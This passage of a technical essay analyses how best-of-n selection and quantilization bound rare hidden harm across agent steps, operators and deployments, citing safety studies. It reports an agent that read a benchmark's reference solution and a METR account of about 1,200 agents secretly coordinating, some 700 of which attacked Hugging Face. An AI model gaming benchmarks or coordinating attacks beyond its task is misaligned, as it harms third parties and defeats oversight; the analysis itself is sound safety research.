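An exact 0.01-quantilizer at every step would be worse than best-of-100. The shortcut fills the whole top one per cent of the ranking, so the quantilizer takes it every time and the damage is certain. Best-of-100 misses the top one per cent in 37 per cent of batches, which over ten steps makes it 95 times less likely to cause the damage in this example. For a single selection, though, the two rules are almost equally safe when harm is rare.

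| Shortcuts needed for harm | Base rate | Best-of-100 at each step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 63-fold |
| 2 | 0.01% | 40% | 4,000-fold |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 10% | 10^9-fold |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 1% | 10^18-fold |

Engineers often design a system so that several things must go wrong before it does damage. Requiring ten shortcuts instead of one divides the base rate of damage by 10^18, but under best-of-100 the rate falls only from 63 per cent to one per cent. The protection depends on each failure being rare, and selecting by a score that favours these failures makes them common. The steps can also come from different users' tasks.

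### When harm simply adds up

The outlook is much better if each step does its own harm and the total is the sum. Suppose that neither the candidates at a step nor the cost of choosing them depends on earlier steps. The single-selection bound then limits the expected cost of each step to n times its base value, and adding the steps together gives

expected total cost ≤ n · (expected total cost under the base distribution)

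The factor does not depend on the number of steps. If each of the ten shortcuts does 1 unit of harm on its own, the base agent's expected total is 0.1. Under best-of-100, the upper bound is 10 and the actual expected total is 6.3. With 1,000 such steps, both expected totals are a hundred times larger, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Using a 0.1-quantilizer at each step can raise a task's expected cost more than tenfold, even when the costs of the steps add, because early steps can determine which situations arise later. For example, a base agent might open an administrator's panel in ten per cent of runs and, once inside, change the settings ten per cent of the time. If changing the settings costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, the base agent's expected cost is 0.01. If each action has the top score at its step, the quantilizer always takes both, and the expected cost rises a hundredfold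 to 1. Selection at the second step accounts for only a tenfold increase, and the rest comes from selection at the first step, which makes the second situation ten times more common.

### Selecting once among whole plans

An agent can avoid the compounding by drawing complete plans and selecting once. Best-of-100 at each of ten steps generates 1,000 steps, and the same amount of computation can produce 100 complete ten-step plans. Choosing the best one raises the probability of the ten-shortcut harm from 10^-20 to at most 10^-18.

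Selection is much weaker when it is applied to whole plans instead of at every step. Best-of-1,024 has a max-divergence of ten bits, which is one bit per step for ten-step plans and a tenth of a bit per step for hundred-step plans. Suppose the score of a k-step plan is the sum of independent step scores, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The best of 1,024 plans then scores about 3.25·√k above average, or 3.25/√k per step. The gain per step is 1.03 for ten steps, 0.51 for forty and 0.32 for a hundred. Keeping it at 1.03 for a hundred steps would take more than 10^24 plans.

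Best-of-4 at every step also gains 1.03 per step for a task of any length, so the two methods can be compared at equal quality on ten-step plans.

| Ten-step plans | Best-of-4 at each step | Best-of-1,024 over whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Steps generated | 40 | 10,240 |
| Average gain per step | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| KL divergence, upper bound | 6.4 nats | 5.9 nats |
| Largest density ratio of a whole plan | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
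| Limit on harm that adds across independent steps | 4-fold | 1,024-fold |

Selecting whole plans and selecting step by step have nearly the same KL divergence, but each gives a tighter limit on a different kind of harm. Selecting whole plans gives a limit about a thousand times tighter on harm that needs a combination of steps, while selecting step by step gives a limit 256 times tighter on harm that each step does separately.

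This arithmetic is consistent with Taylor's finding, as summarized by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences of moves with a fixed q loses nearly all its advantage per move as the game gets longer. Shrinking q fast enough to keep that advantage makes the permitted harm grow exponentially. Taylor also considered independent games in which the score and the hidden harm both add up across games. In that case, selecting separately in each game keeps the n-fold limit.

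### Selecting block by block

Between these two extremes, a system can select after every block of several steps. The exponent in n^k is then the number of selections, not the number of individual actions. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a robot controller that does this. In each round, a model proposes four short action sequences, each paired with a prediction of what will follow. A selector scores the pairs, and the robot carries out the winning sequence, observes the result and plans again. Twenty rounds would allow a density ratio of 4^20, or about 10^12.

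KL divergence adds up over blocks in the same way as max-divergence. *CoDe* (2025), on image generators that remove noise in T small steps, bounds the KL divergence of selecting among N candidates after every B steps by

(ln N − (N−1)/N) · T/B

This is the single-selection formula times the number of selections. Beirami and colleagues extended their bounds to language models that select block by block.

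*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such bounds for a method that selects after every 16 tokens to improve whichever of several objectives is doing worst. The reported bounds are about 15 times the value from the single-selection formula, which implies about 15 selections per answer. The largest possible density ratio also follows from this number of selections.

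| Candidates per block | KL bound (nats) | Largest density ratio, 15 selections | Reward on the worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 33,000 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 10^9 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.27 |

Going from 8 to 16 candidates adds 0.14 to the reward and loosens the limit on rare harm by a factor of 33,000.

Partial selection is popular because it makes better use of computation. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) analyses a search that chooses which intermediate states get more samples. With normally distributed rewards, the search beats best-of-N by a margin that grows with √(log N), as if it had a larger sampling budget. But partial selection can also loosen the harm bound. Choosing one of 32 half-finished plans, then one of 32 ways to finish it, takes about as much computation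 as drawing 32 complete plans, but it allows a density ratio of 32 × 32 = 1,024 instead of 32.

### Kosoy's quantilal policies

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to tasks in which each step affects the next. She uses a finite *Markov decision process*, a model of sequential choice with a finite list of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. Each state s has a known reward R(s), the proxy score, and an unknown non-negative penalty P(s), the hidden cost. Later steps count for less. Kosoy assumes only that the penalty averages at most 1 under a trusted base policy σ. A constant η converts penalties into units of reward.

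Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, after discounting later steps. The worst value that π can have under these assumptions is

E_π[R] − η · max over s of ( Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) )

The reason is that an adversary who set the penalties would do the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state where the ratio is highest. If the base policy spends a thousandth of its time in that state, the penalty there can be as large as 1,000. A policy that spends a tenth of its time there then incurs an average penalty of 100, which equals the ratio. The logarithm of this largest ratio is the max-divergence between the two distributions over states. Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it has the highest guaranteed value.

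In the administrator's panel example, selecting separately at each step made the changed-settings state 100 times more common. A policy that keeps every ratio at or below 10 can open the panel every time, as long as it then changes the settings in only the usual 10 per cent of cases. This policy adjusts for how unusual its situation already is, which a fresh 0.1-quantilizer at each step does not do.

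Kosoy proved that some quantilal policy needs to know only the time and the current state, not how the agent got there. If the discount is geometric, meaning that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it doesn't need the time either. Unlike an optimal policy, which can always pick a single action in each state, a quantilal policy may have to randomize, for the same reason that a quantilizer does.

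The guaranteed value can be computed by linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The adversary chooses penalties that minimize the best achievable value, and both the limit on the average penalty and the conditions that define the best achievable value are linear. With geometric discounting, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem's description. Kosoy gave a polynomial-time method for approximating a quantilal policy to any accuracy, then noted that an exact one can also be computed in polynomial time.

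This is possible because penalties are assumed to attach to states and add over time. A policy can quantilize every choice in a long series of unrelated choices and still keep the ratio at 1/q, if the state records only the latest action. It therefore keeps the full gain from quantilizing at every step, which selection over whole plans cannot do. The guarantee also holds when steps are linked, where the simple n-fold bound failed.

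The quantilal policy's guarantee covers harm from combinations of actions only if the states record enough to distinguish those combinations. Suppose the state in the ten-shortcut example includes the number of shortcuts taken so far. The state with all ten has a base rate of 10^-20, so a policy that reaches it in one run in a hundred has a ratio of 10^18 and a worthless guarantee. The quantilal policy would avoid that state. If the state records only the latest action, the ratio never exceeds 100 and no penalty on states can represent the harm. A designer could make the state the entire history, but with 100 possible actions at each of ten steps there are 10^20 histories, too many for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states to be practical.

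### Whole demonstrations in Carey's experiments

Carey's three simulated tasks also took many steps, but he ranked each recorded game by its total faulty score. Selection therefore happens once per game, and an exact quantilizer would have a density ratio of at most 1/q over whole games.

He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although his description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. The strictest setting, q = 0.01, left very little data to learn from.

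| Task | Demonstrations | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 38 | 4 |

Quantilizing had beaten plain imitation in Hopper, which had the most data. Carey had expected quantilizing to do well there because human players who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so the top demonstrations were truly better. Stricter selection raised the faulty score in Mountain Car and Hopper, but there was no clear trend in Video Pinball.

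Imitating the selected games moment by moment, as Carey's networks did, can also lose part of the guarantee. Suppose half the selected players turn left at two successive forks and the other half turn right at both. A network given only the current fork learns to turn each way half the time, so it mixes left and right in half its runs, although no selected player did. It still turns left at each fork as often as the selected players do, so expected costs that depend on only one fork are unchanged. But if mixing the two turns causes a crash, the network crashes in half its runs, even if the base players never mixed them. Kosoy's result on memory has the same limitation, since replacing a policy with a memoryless one preserves how often it visits each state but not the combinations of states within a run.

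### Language-model agents that select at every turn

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step selection on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. At each turn, one language model proposed N actions, a stronger model picked the one most likely to make real progress, and the agent carried out only that one. The proposing models were K2-Horizon and Qwen3.6, and the selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each configuration had four attempts per task.

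The table averages over the two selectors. Its last column applies the N^k limit to a run of average length.

| Proposing model | N | Pass rate | Average turns | Tokens generated | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1× | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9× | 10^25 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 35 | 5.6–6.3× | 10^32 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1× | 1 |
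| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7× | 10^24 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7× | 10^31 |

A density ratio of 10^25 gives no useful protection against harm that takes a whole run to carry out. Kosoy's algorithm cannot help either, because the researchers define the agent's state as the complete history of the task. The probability of a typical run changes far less than the limit allows, since an action that the model would take half the time can become at most twice as likely. The limit matters for runs made up of unlikely actions that the selector keeps preferring.

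The bound is much more reassuring for harm that adds up across turns. Suppose every turn has the same small base risk, whatever came before it. With K2-Horizon and N = 4, selection can raise the risk per turn fourfold, but the run has 41 turns instead of 70, so the total risk rises by a factor of at most 2.4. This somewhat understates the risk from selection, because the chosen turns also contained longer chains of commands.

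Small preferences at each turn changed whole runs considerably. The selectors favoured editing files or running tests over only reading files, and they tended to reject repeats of failed commands. An automated judge read 360 runs on the harder tasks and found that the agent got stuck in a loop 14 to 18 percentage points less often with selection. It flagged risky actions in 3 per cent of K2-Horizon's unselected runs and 10 per cent of Qwen3.6's, and selection did not change these rates by a statistically clear amount.

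Bhandari and colleagues also prove that selection improves expected reward if the chosen actions are on average at least as good as a base draw, judged as if the base model took over afterwards. The average is over situations that the selecting agent reaches, so the selector can be wrong at some turns. The condition concerns only the reward, so a selector can satisfy it while steering the agent towards situations with a higher hidden cost.

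To check for cheating, the researchers had another automated judge examine all 2,300 successful attempts. It flagged 4 of the 430 attempts without selection (0.9 per cent) and 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7 per cent), and the count did not grow with N. This is good evidence that selection didn't make common shortcuts more frequent on these tasks. But the check can't detect a harm whose frequency rose from one run in a billion to one in 10,000, an increase that N = 4 would permit after only nine turns. The judge was also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was one of the selectors, so it may miss the same problems.

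One of the flagged runs closely resembles the ten-shortcut example. At turn 21, the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, on the grounds that the code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it picked actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Each choice looked like progress, and the later ones were probably not rare, because a model that has just opened a repository is likely to propose reading it.

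### Whether agents can select among complete runs

Selecting among complete runs would avoid this compounding, and it can also perform better. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) compared both methods on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and file handling. With GPT-4.1 and four candidates, choosing among complete runs raised accuracy from 55.8 to 63.0 per cent, while choosing at every step raised it to 58.8 per cent. Step-by-step selection did better on the 26 hardest questions, but only by ten correct answers to eight.

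Choosing well among complete runs is difficult. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested self-assessment, pairwise comparison and majority voting, and all three selected a correct run less often than one was available. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) addresses this by summarizing what the agent did in each run, then having a judge compare the summaries.

Complete runs also have side effects before anyone selects among them. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on someone's own machine has no obvious way to try a task N times in parallel, since there is only one machine. If an operator actually carries out all N runs, and each does its harm independently, the expected total harm is N times that of one base run. This equals the worst-case limit on expected harm from selecting one run, but here the harm occurs whichever run scores highest.

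### Selecting at only a few steps

Bhandari and colleagues suggest selecting only at some turns to save computation. This would also tighten the guarantee. Choosing among four candidates at five of 41 turns allows a density ratio of up to 4^5 = 1,024, compared with about 10^25 for selecting at every turn.

An operator can also set a limit M for the whole task. Before each step, the agent chooses how many candidates to draw, and it can base that choice on everything that has happened so far. As long as the product of these numbers never exceeds M, no run becomes more than M times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Once the product reaches M, the agent takes a single draw from the base distribution at each remaining step. Differential privacy, a theory of how much a system can reveal about any one person's data, uses a similar running total in its composition theorems.

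With M = 1,024 and the normally distributed step scores used earlier, ten selections between two candidates gain 5.6 standard deviations in total. Five selections among four gain 5.1, and a single step with 1,024 candidates gains 3.2. Selecting once among 1,024 whole ten-step plans gains 10.3 under the same limit, but requires generating about 500 times as many steps as the ten selections between two. The model assumes that every step matters equally and that the selector ranks candidates perfectly. On Terminal-Bench, two candidates per turn performed about the same as no selection, so an agent with a small allowance may do better to use it to choose among more candidates at the turns that matter most.

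## Many sessions and many operators on one system

A limit on selection within one task covers one agent's work, but a model usually serves many people at once. Suppose fifty operators send the same request to the same model, each runs best-of-100, and one base draw in 100,000 is harmful. Each operator gets a harmful answer with probability at most 0.1 per cent, but together they generate 5,000 candidates. The group's overall risk depends on how the fifty answers are used.

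### Using every answer, or only the best one

If all fifty operators use their answers, the expected costs add, as they do for independent steps of a task, and the n-fold limit also applies to their total. Together they use at most 0.05 harmful answers on average, compared with 0.0005 if each had taken a single draw. The chance that at least one answer is harmful is at most 4.9 per cent.

Suppose a manager collects the fifty answers and keeps only the one with the highest proxy score. The highest-scoring of all 5,000 candidates also had the highest score in its own batch, so it is always among the fifty. The result is exactly best-of-5,000, and its largest density ratio is 5,000 instead of 100, even though the manager looked at only fifty answers. If she ranks the fifty by a different score from the one the operators used, the result is no longer exactly best-of-5,000, but the density ratio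 still can't exceed 5,000.

Which arrangement is safer depends on where the harmful candidates rank.

| Position of the harmful candidates | Chance of harm, all fifty answers used | Chance of harm, only the best answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the score | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Around score quantile 0.99 | 1.8% | Practically zero |
| At the very top | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Pooling removes harmful candidates that rank high but not at the very top, because a batch of 5,000 almost always contains something that scores higher. In the worst case, a harmful candidate outranks everything else, so it wins both its own batch and the final comparison, and pooling gives no protection against its release.

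### When any operator can act alone

In both arrangements, someone has to draw a harmful candidate before anything can go wrong. A different risk arises when a harmful plan is already available and any one of several people can carry it out. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analysed this situation. Its examples include a group of scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery and twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Everyone involved wants what is best for all, and they disagree only because their estimates contain errors.

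In their model, an initiative has a true value V\*. Each of N agents sees V\* plus an independent random error, and acts if the resulting estimate is positive. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the error, so that F(x) is the probability of an error no greater than x. One agent wrongly carries out a harmful initiative with probability 1 − F(−V\*), and the chance that at least one of them does so is

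1 − F(−V\*)^N

If V\* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a single agent acts 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 49.9 per cent with four agents, 57.8 per cent with five, 82 per cent with ten and 99.98 per cent with fifty.

No agent is biased, but the group acts on its most optimistic judgement, which becomes more optimistic as the group grows. The highest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, and the highest of fifty is 2.25 above it. The group is using the highest of many scores for a single candidate, whereas best-of-n scores many candidates once each and picks the one with the highest score.

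The same can happen with checkers. If fifty operators test the same faulty program, and each has an independent checker that passes one wrong candidate in 1,000, there is a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a pass and deploys it.

Bostrom and colleagues compared several remedies, including a majority vote, which replaces the highest estimate with the median. With five agents and V\* = −1, a majority wrongly approves the initiative 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent when any agent can act alone.

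If the agents cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate before acting. A careful bidder at an auction does something similar, bidding less because winning suggests an overestimate. Each agent should judge the initiative's value on the assumption that all the others have judged it not worth doing. When true values also follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four agents carry out the harmful initiative 8.8 per cent of the time instead of 49.9 per cent. They also miss some good initiatives. They carry out one worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time, whereas without the higher threshold they would almost always carry it out.

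Requiring unanimous approval would create the opposite problem, since one pessimist could block a good plan. With five agents, a plan worth +1 would fail 57.8 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, but operators who rank plans with the same reward model share its errors. If their errors are identical, someone acts on the harmful plan 15.9 per cent of the time, however many operators there are, and a majority vote approves it just as often. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but a vote among operators who all rely on the same score gives no protection against hidden cost.

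Bostrom and colleagues conceded that much historical progress came from mavericks, and that a rule of deferring to one's peers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. They suggested that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons, in which case the curse partly corrected for this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, takes up their concession and defends unilateral action. The historical dispute does not affect the arithmetic. For a group of operators, the practical question is whether anything else already holds them back from acting, and little may do so where each of them can deploy a plan at the press of a button.

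### A limit on the total number of draws

One limit covers all the arrangements in which harm has to come from a new candidate. Let N be the total number of raw draws, by everyone and in every session, and suppose each draw is harmful with probability at most p. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(any harmful candidate is ever produced) ≤ N · p

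Operators can release a harmful candidate only if the model produces one, so N·p is also an upper bound on the chance of any harmful release. This bound holds however the operators divide the draws into sessions, score the candidates or pool the results. Ten sessions of best-of-100 have the same bound as one session of best-of-1,000. If requests differ in risk, the bound is the sum of each draw's probability of producing a harmful candidate.

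The derivation doesn't require the draws to be independent. If the operators decide as they go how many draws to take, the expected number of draws can replace N, as long as each draw is harmful with probability at most p regardless of what came before.

The limit is cautious because it counts harmful candidates even if they are not selected. When harm is unrelated to the score, best-of-100 returns only one in a hundred of the harmful candidates it generates. However, the limit covers only harm that a single candidate can do, so it misses harm that comes from combining harmless-looking steps, as in the example of the ten shortcuts.

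In a popular service, even a very small p produces harm regularly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer one time in a million. It produces one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any day is 63 per cent. If the service ran best-of-100 on every query, it would generate an average of 100 harmful candidates a day, and in the worst case nearly all of them would reach users.

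### What clean test samples can certify

All of these limits depend on p, which a developer has to estimate. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 samples from the base distribution and finds nothing harmful. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 0.0003, so the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3 in 10,000. Even with p below that level, the risk from best-of-100 could still be as high as 3 per cent.

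After T clean samples, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of at least one bad draw in the next N is 1 − 0.05^(N/T), which is close to 3N/T when N is much smaller than T.

| Use of the model | Raw draws | Limit on the chance of harm after 10,000 clean samples | Clean samples needed to bring the limit to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1 | 0.03% | 300 |
| One best-of-100 selection | 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
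| Fifty operators, best-of-100 each | 5,000 | 78% | 1.5 million |
| A million best-of-100 selections | 100 million | None | 30 billion |

To certify any use of the model at one per cent, a developer needs about 300 times as many clean samples as that use will draw. Testing can therefore certify a few careful selections at this standard, but not mass use.

A developer can get a tighter bound on risk from the same number of judgements by testing the answers that best-of-100 returns. If 10,000 of these are tested and none is harmful, the risk per released answer is below 0.03 per cent, and the chance that any of the fifty operators releases something harmful is below 1.5 per cent. The test requires a million raw draws, but only the 10,000 winners have to be judged, which helps when judging is expensive. But the result holds only for the score and the n used in the test, whereas a limit on p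 for the base distribution holds for every method of choosing.

Neither kind of test covers harm that the judges fail to recognize.

### Ten thousand answers to the same query

Angell and colleagues measured how much harm a test with few samples can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT to five open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they generated one answer greedily, always taking the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0. An automated judge scored every answer for harmfulness.

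| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples per query, the number of queries Olmo-3-7B failed rose from one to 56. The models' safety ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per query, but less safe with more than about 1,000.

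Errors by the judge could have inflated these numbers, because a rare misjudgement has many chances to occur in 10,000 draws. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63 per cent of safe queries as failures. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, since a uniform error rate of about 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce all of its flagged queries. That rate would explain only 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of its failures are probably real, unless the judge was much less accurate on that model's answers.

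The models are small and none of them reasons at length before answering, so the percentages are a poor guide to the most capable systems of 2026. The finding about method is likely to apply more widely. A model can answer 98 per cent of queries safely when sampled once on each, yet produce a harmful answer to most of them when sampled repeatedly.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, a technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They drew answers from a second distribution in which harmful ones are more common. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second distribution, and averaged over all the draws. This weight is the inverse of a density ratio, and it corrects for having sampled from the second distribution instead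 of the original. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

The estimates are right on average, but a run of a few hundred samples will usually miss a kind of harm that the second distribution rarely produces, so importance sampling works better for measuring a known harm than for finding an unknown one.

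Finding examples of rare behaviour remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for building a sampler that returns realistic transcripts showing a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method did better than a baseline that repeatedly samples the original model and trains it on the transcripts that show the behaviour. Like any retry loop, this baseline needs about 1/p draws per example, where p is the probability that a draw shows the behaviour.

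### Why the spread of risk across queries matters

Each query to a model has its own p. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent. If a thousand people ask for the same thing in their own words, the riskiest phrasing may account for nearly all of the total risk. Ten thousand harmless answers to one phrasing are therefore little evidence about another. To limit the average p over a service's traffic, a developer has to sample the queries as well as the answers.

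For a given average failure rate, repeated sampling does most damage when the risk is spread thinly over many queries. For example, two hypothetical models might each give harmful answers one time in 1,000 on average. Model A does so with probability 0.001 on every query, while model B always does so on one query in 1,000 and never on the rest. Testing with one draw per query cannot distinguish them. With 1,000 draws per query, model A gives at least one harmful answer to 63 per cent of queries, and model B to 0.1 per cent.

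Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a scaling law. They assume that p varies across queries according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of queries that have produced no harmful answer after N draws each is then approximately

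( Γ(α+β) / Γ(β) ) · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. After N draws, the queries that are still clean are mostly those with p below about 1/N. The parameter α sets how common such queries are. When α is small, many queries have a p very close to zero and the clean share shrinks slowly. Each tenfold increase in N divides the clean share by 10^α, which is 1.3 for α = 0.1, 2.5 for α = 0.4 and 10 for α = 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 26 per cent of queries are clean after 100 draws, 11 per cent after 1,000 and 4 per cent after 10,000.

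They tested the law on 159 harmful requests in 12 set-ups. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would have failed after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed failure rate as its true p, was off by 12 points because it treats a request with no failures in 100 attempts as safe, when its true p could easily be one in 500.

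These were deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. The Beta assumption also implies that every query fails eventually. If some queries can never fail (p = 0), the share of queries that have failed will level off, and a forecast far beyond the data will be too pessimistic.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tried yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how the risk grows with the number of different queries. If query i produces the behaviour with probability p_i, the chance of seeing it at least once across n queries, with one answer to each, is

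1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

They found that this chance can be high even when no single query has a high p. But a few queries often account for most of the risk, so they focus on the largest values of p. They take the ten riskiest queries in a test set and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of how rare such queries are to −ln(−ln p). Extending the line predicts p for the riskiest query in a larger set.

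An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = e^−16, about one in nine million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = e^−12, about one in 160,000. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a quarter. The extrapolation applies the same proportional fall to every further tenfold increase in queries, which gives 9 at 10,000 queries and 6.75 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have a p of about 0.1 per cent, more than 10,000 times that of the riskiest of 100.

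When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the largest p among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once were less accurate, typically off by a factor of about 20 when they used 1,000 test queries. An error that large has the same effect on the raw-draw limit as mistaking best-of-100 for best-of-5. The forecasts are still more useful than reporting that a small test found nothing.

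Different operators also give a model different standing instructions, which change the base distribution. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for uses such as sales or medical advice, then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for instance, to seek more power or to avoid being shut down. They forecast the highest probability of the model choosing such an option with an average error of 0.05. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in practice.

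All these forecasts assume that queries in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues fitted a similar forecast to 30 per cent of their reworded requests, and it was reliable on the other 70 per cent. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets, which makes the test requests easier to forecast than new ones. People who want a harmful answer will also change their queries when they are refused, and a sample of past traffic cannot show what they will try next.

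### Agents that exchange messages

Dependence between draws does not break the raw-draw limit, but it changes how harmful acts cluster. Suppose 1,000 agents each do something harmful with probability 0.001. If they are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does harm, and when any do, it is usually only one or two. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance of any harm is only 0.1 per cent, but then all 1,000 do it at once. The average number of harmful acts is one in both cases. The limit on expected cost still holds if costs add, but they may not, because a thousand simultaneous failures may do far more damage than a thousand separate ones.

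Communication creates a more serious problem, because it can change p itself. Suppose the 1,000 agents act one after another and each can read what the earlier ones did. Each does harm with probability 0.001 until one of them has done harm, and with probability 0.9 after that. The chance of at least one harmful act is still 63 per cent, because every agent up to the first offender behaves as it would alone. But the average number of harmful acts rises from 1 to about 330. If the agents influence one another before any of them has done harm, the 63 per cent no longer holds, and a p measured on isolated agents doesn't limit the chance of harm.

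An incident in July 2026 suggests that such influence can be strong. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a computer-security benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The share of agents on their message board who joined the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed that a method of access worked.

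These 1,200 agents were far from independent draws. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined partly to help the others. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

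Sharing discoveries also brings back the compounding that comes from selecting at every step. When hundreds of agents adopt the most promising result any of them has found, the next round of work starts from it. Nobody at OpenAI had set up this selection, but each round can make a given line of work more likely by a factor of up to the number of agents, just as a manager choosing among fifty answers can make a given answer up to fifty times more likely.

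The incident had no comparison group of isolated agents working on the same tasks with the same discoveries, and an agent that had found the method of access alone might also have used it. The percentages describe only agents that used the message board, a small part of all those launched. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which gave them an unusual incentive to look for ways to cheat. METR also had to rely on AI systems for much of the reading, and it caught several of their errors. There is good evidence that the agents shared methods and divided up work, but no reliable estimate of how much communication raised each agent's probability of joining the attack.

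An operator who cannot guarantee isolation can treat the whole connected group as one raw draw. Then p is the probability that a group of that size, exchanging messages freely, does something harmful. The raw-draw limit applies again, but far fewer tests are available. Ten clean trials of the entire group would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk per trial is below 26 per cent.

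## Training on selected outputs and selecting again

Every limit so far applies to a fixed base distribution. But developers often train a model on selected outputs, so that one draw from the new model is about as good as the best of several from the old one, and then select among the new model's outputs. The distribution of selected outputs in one round becomes the base distribution for the next, so the density ratios multiply.

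### Five rounds of best-of-4

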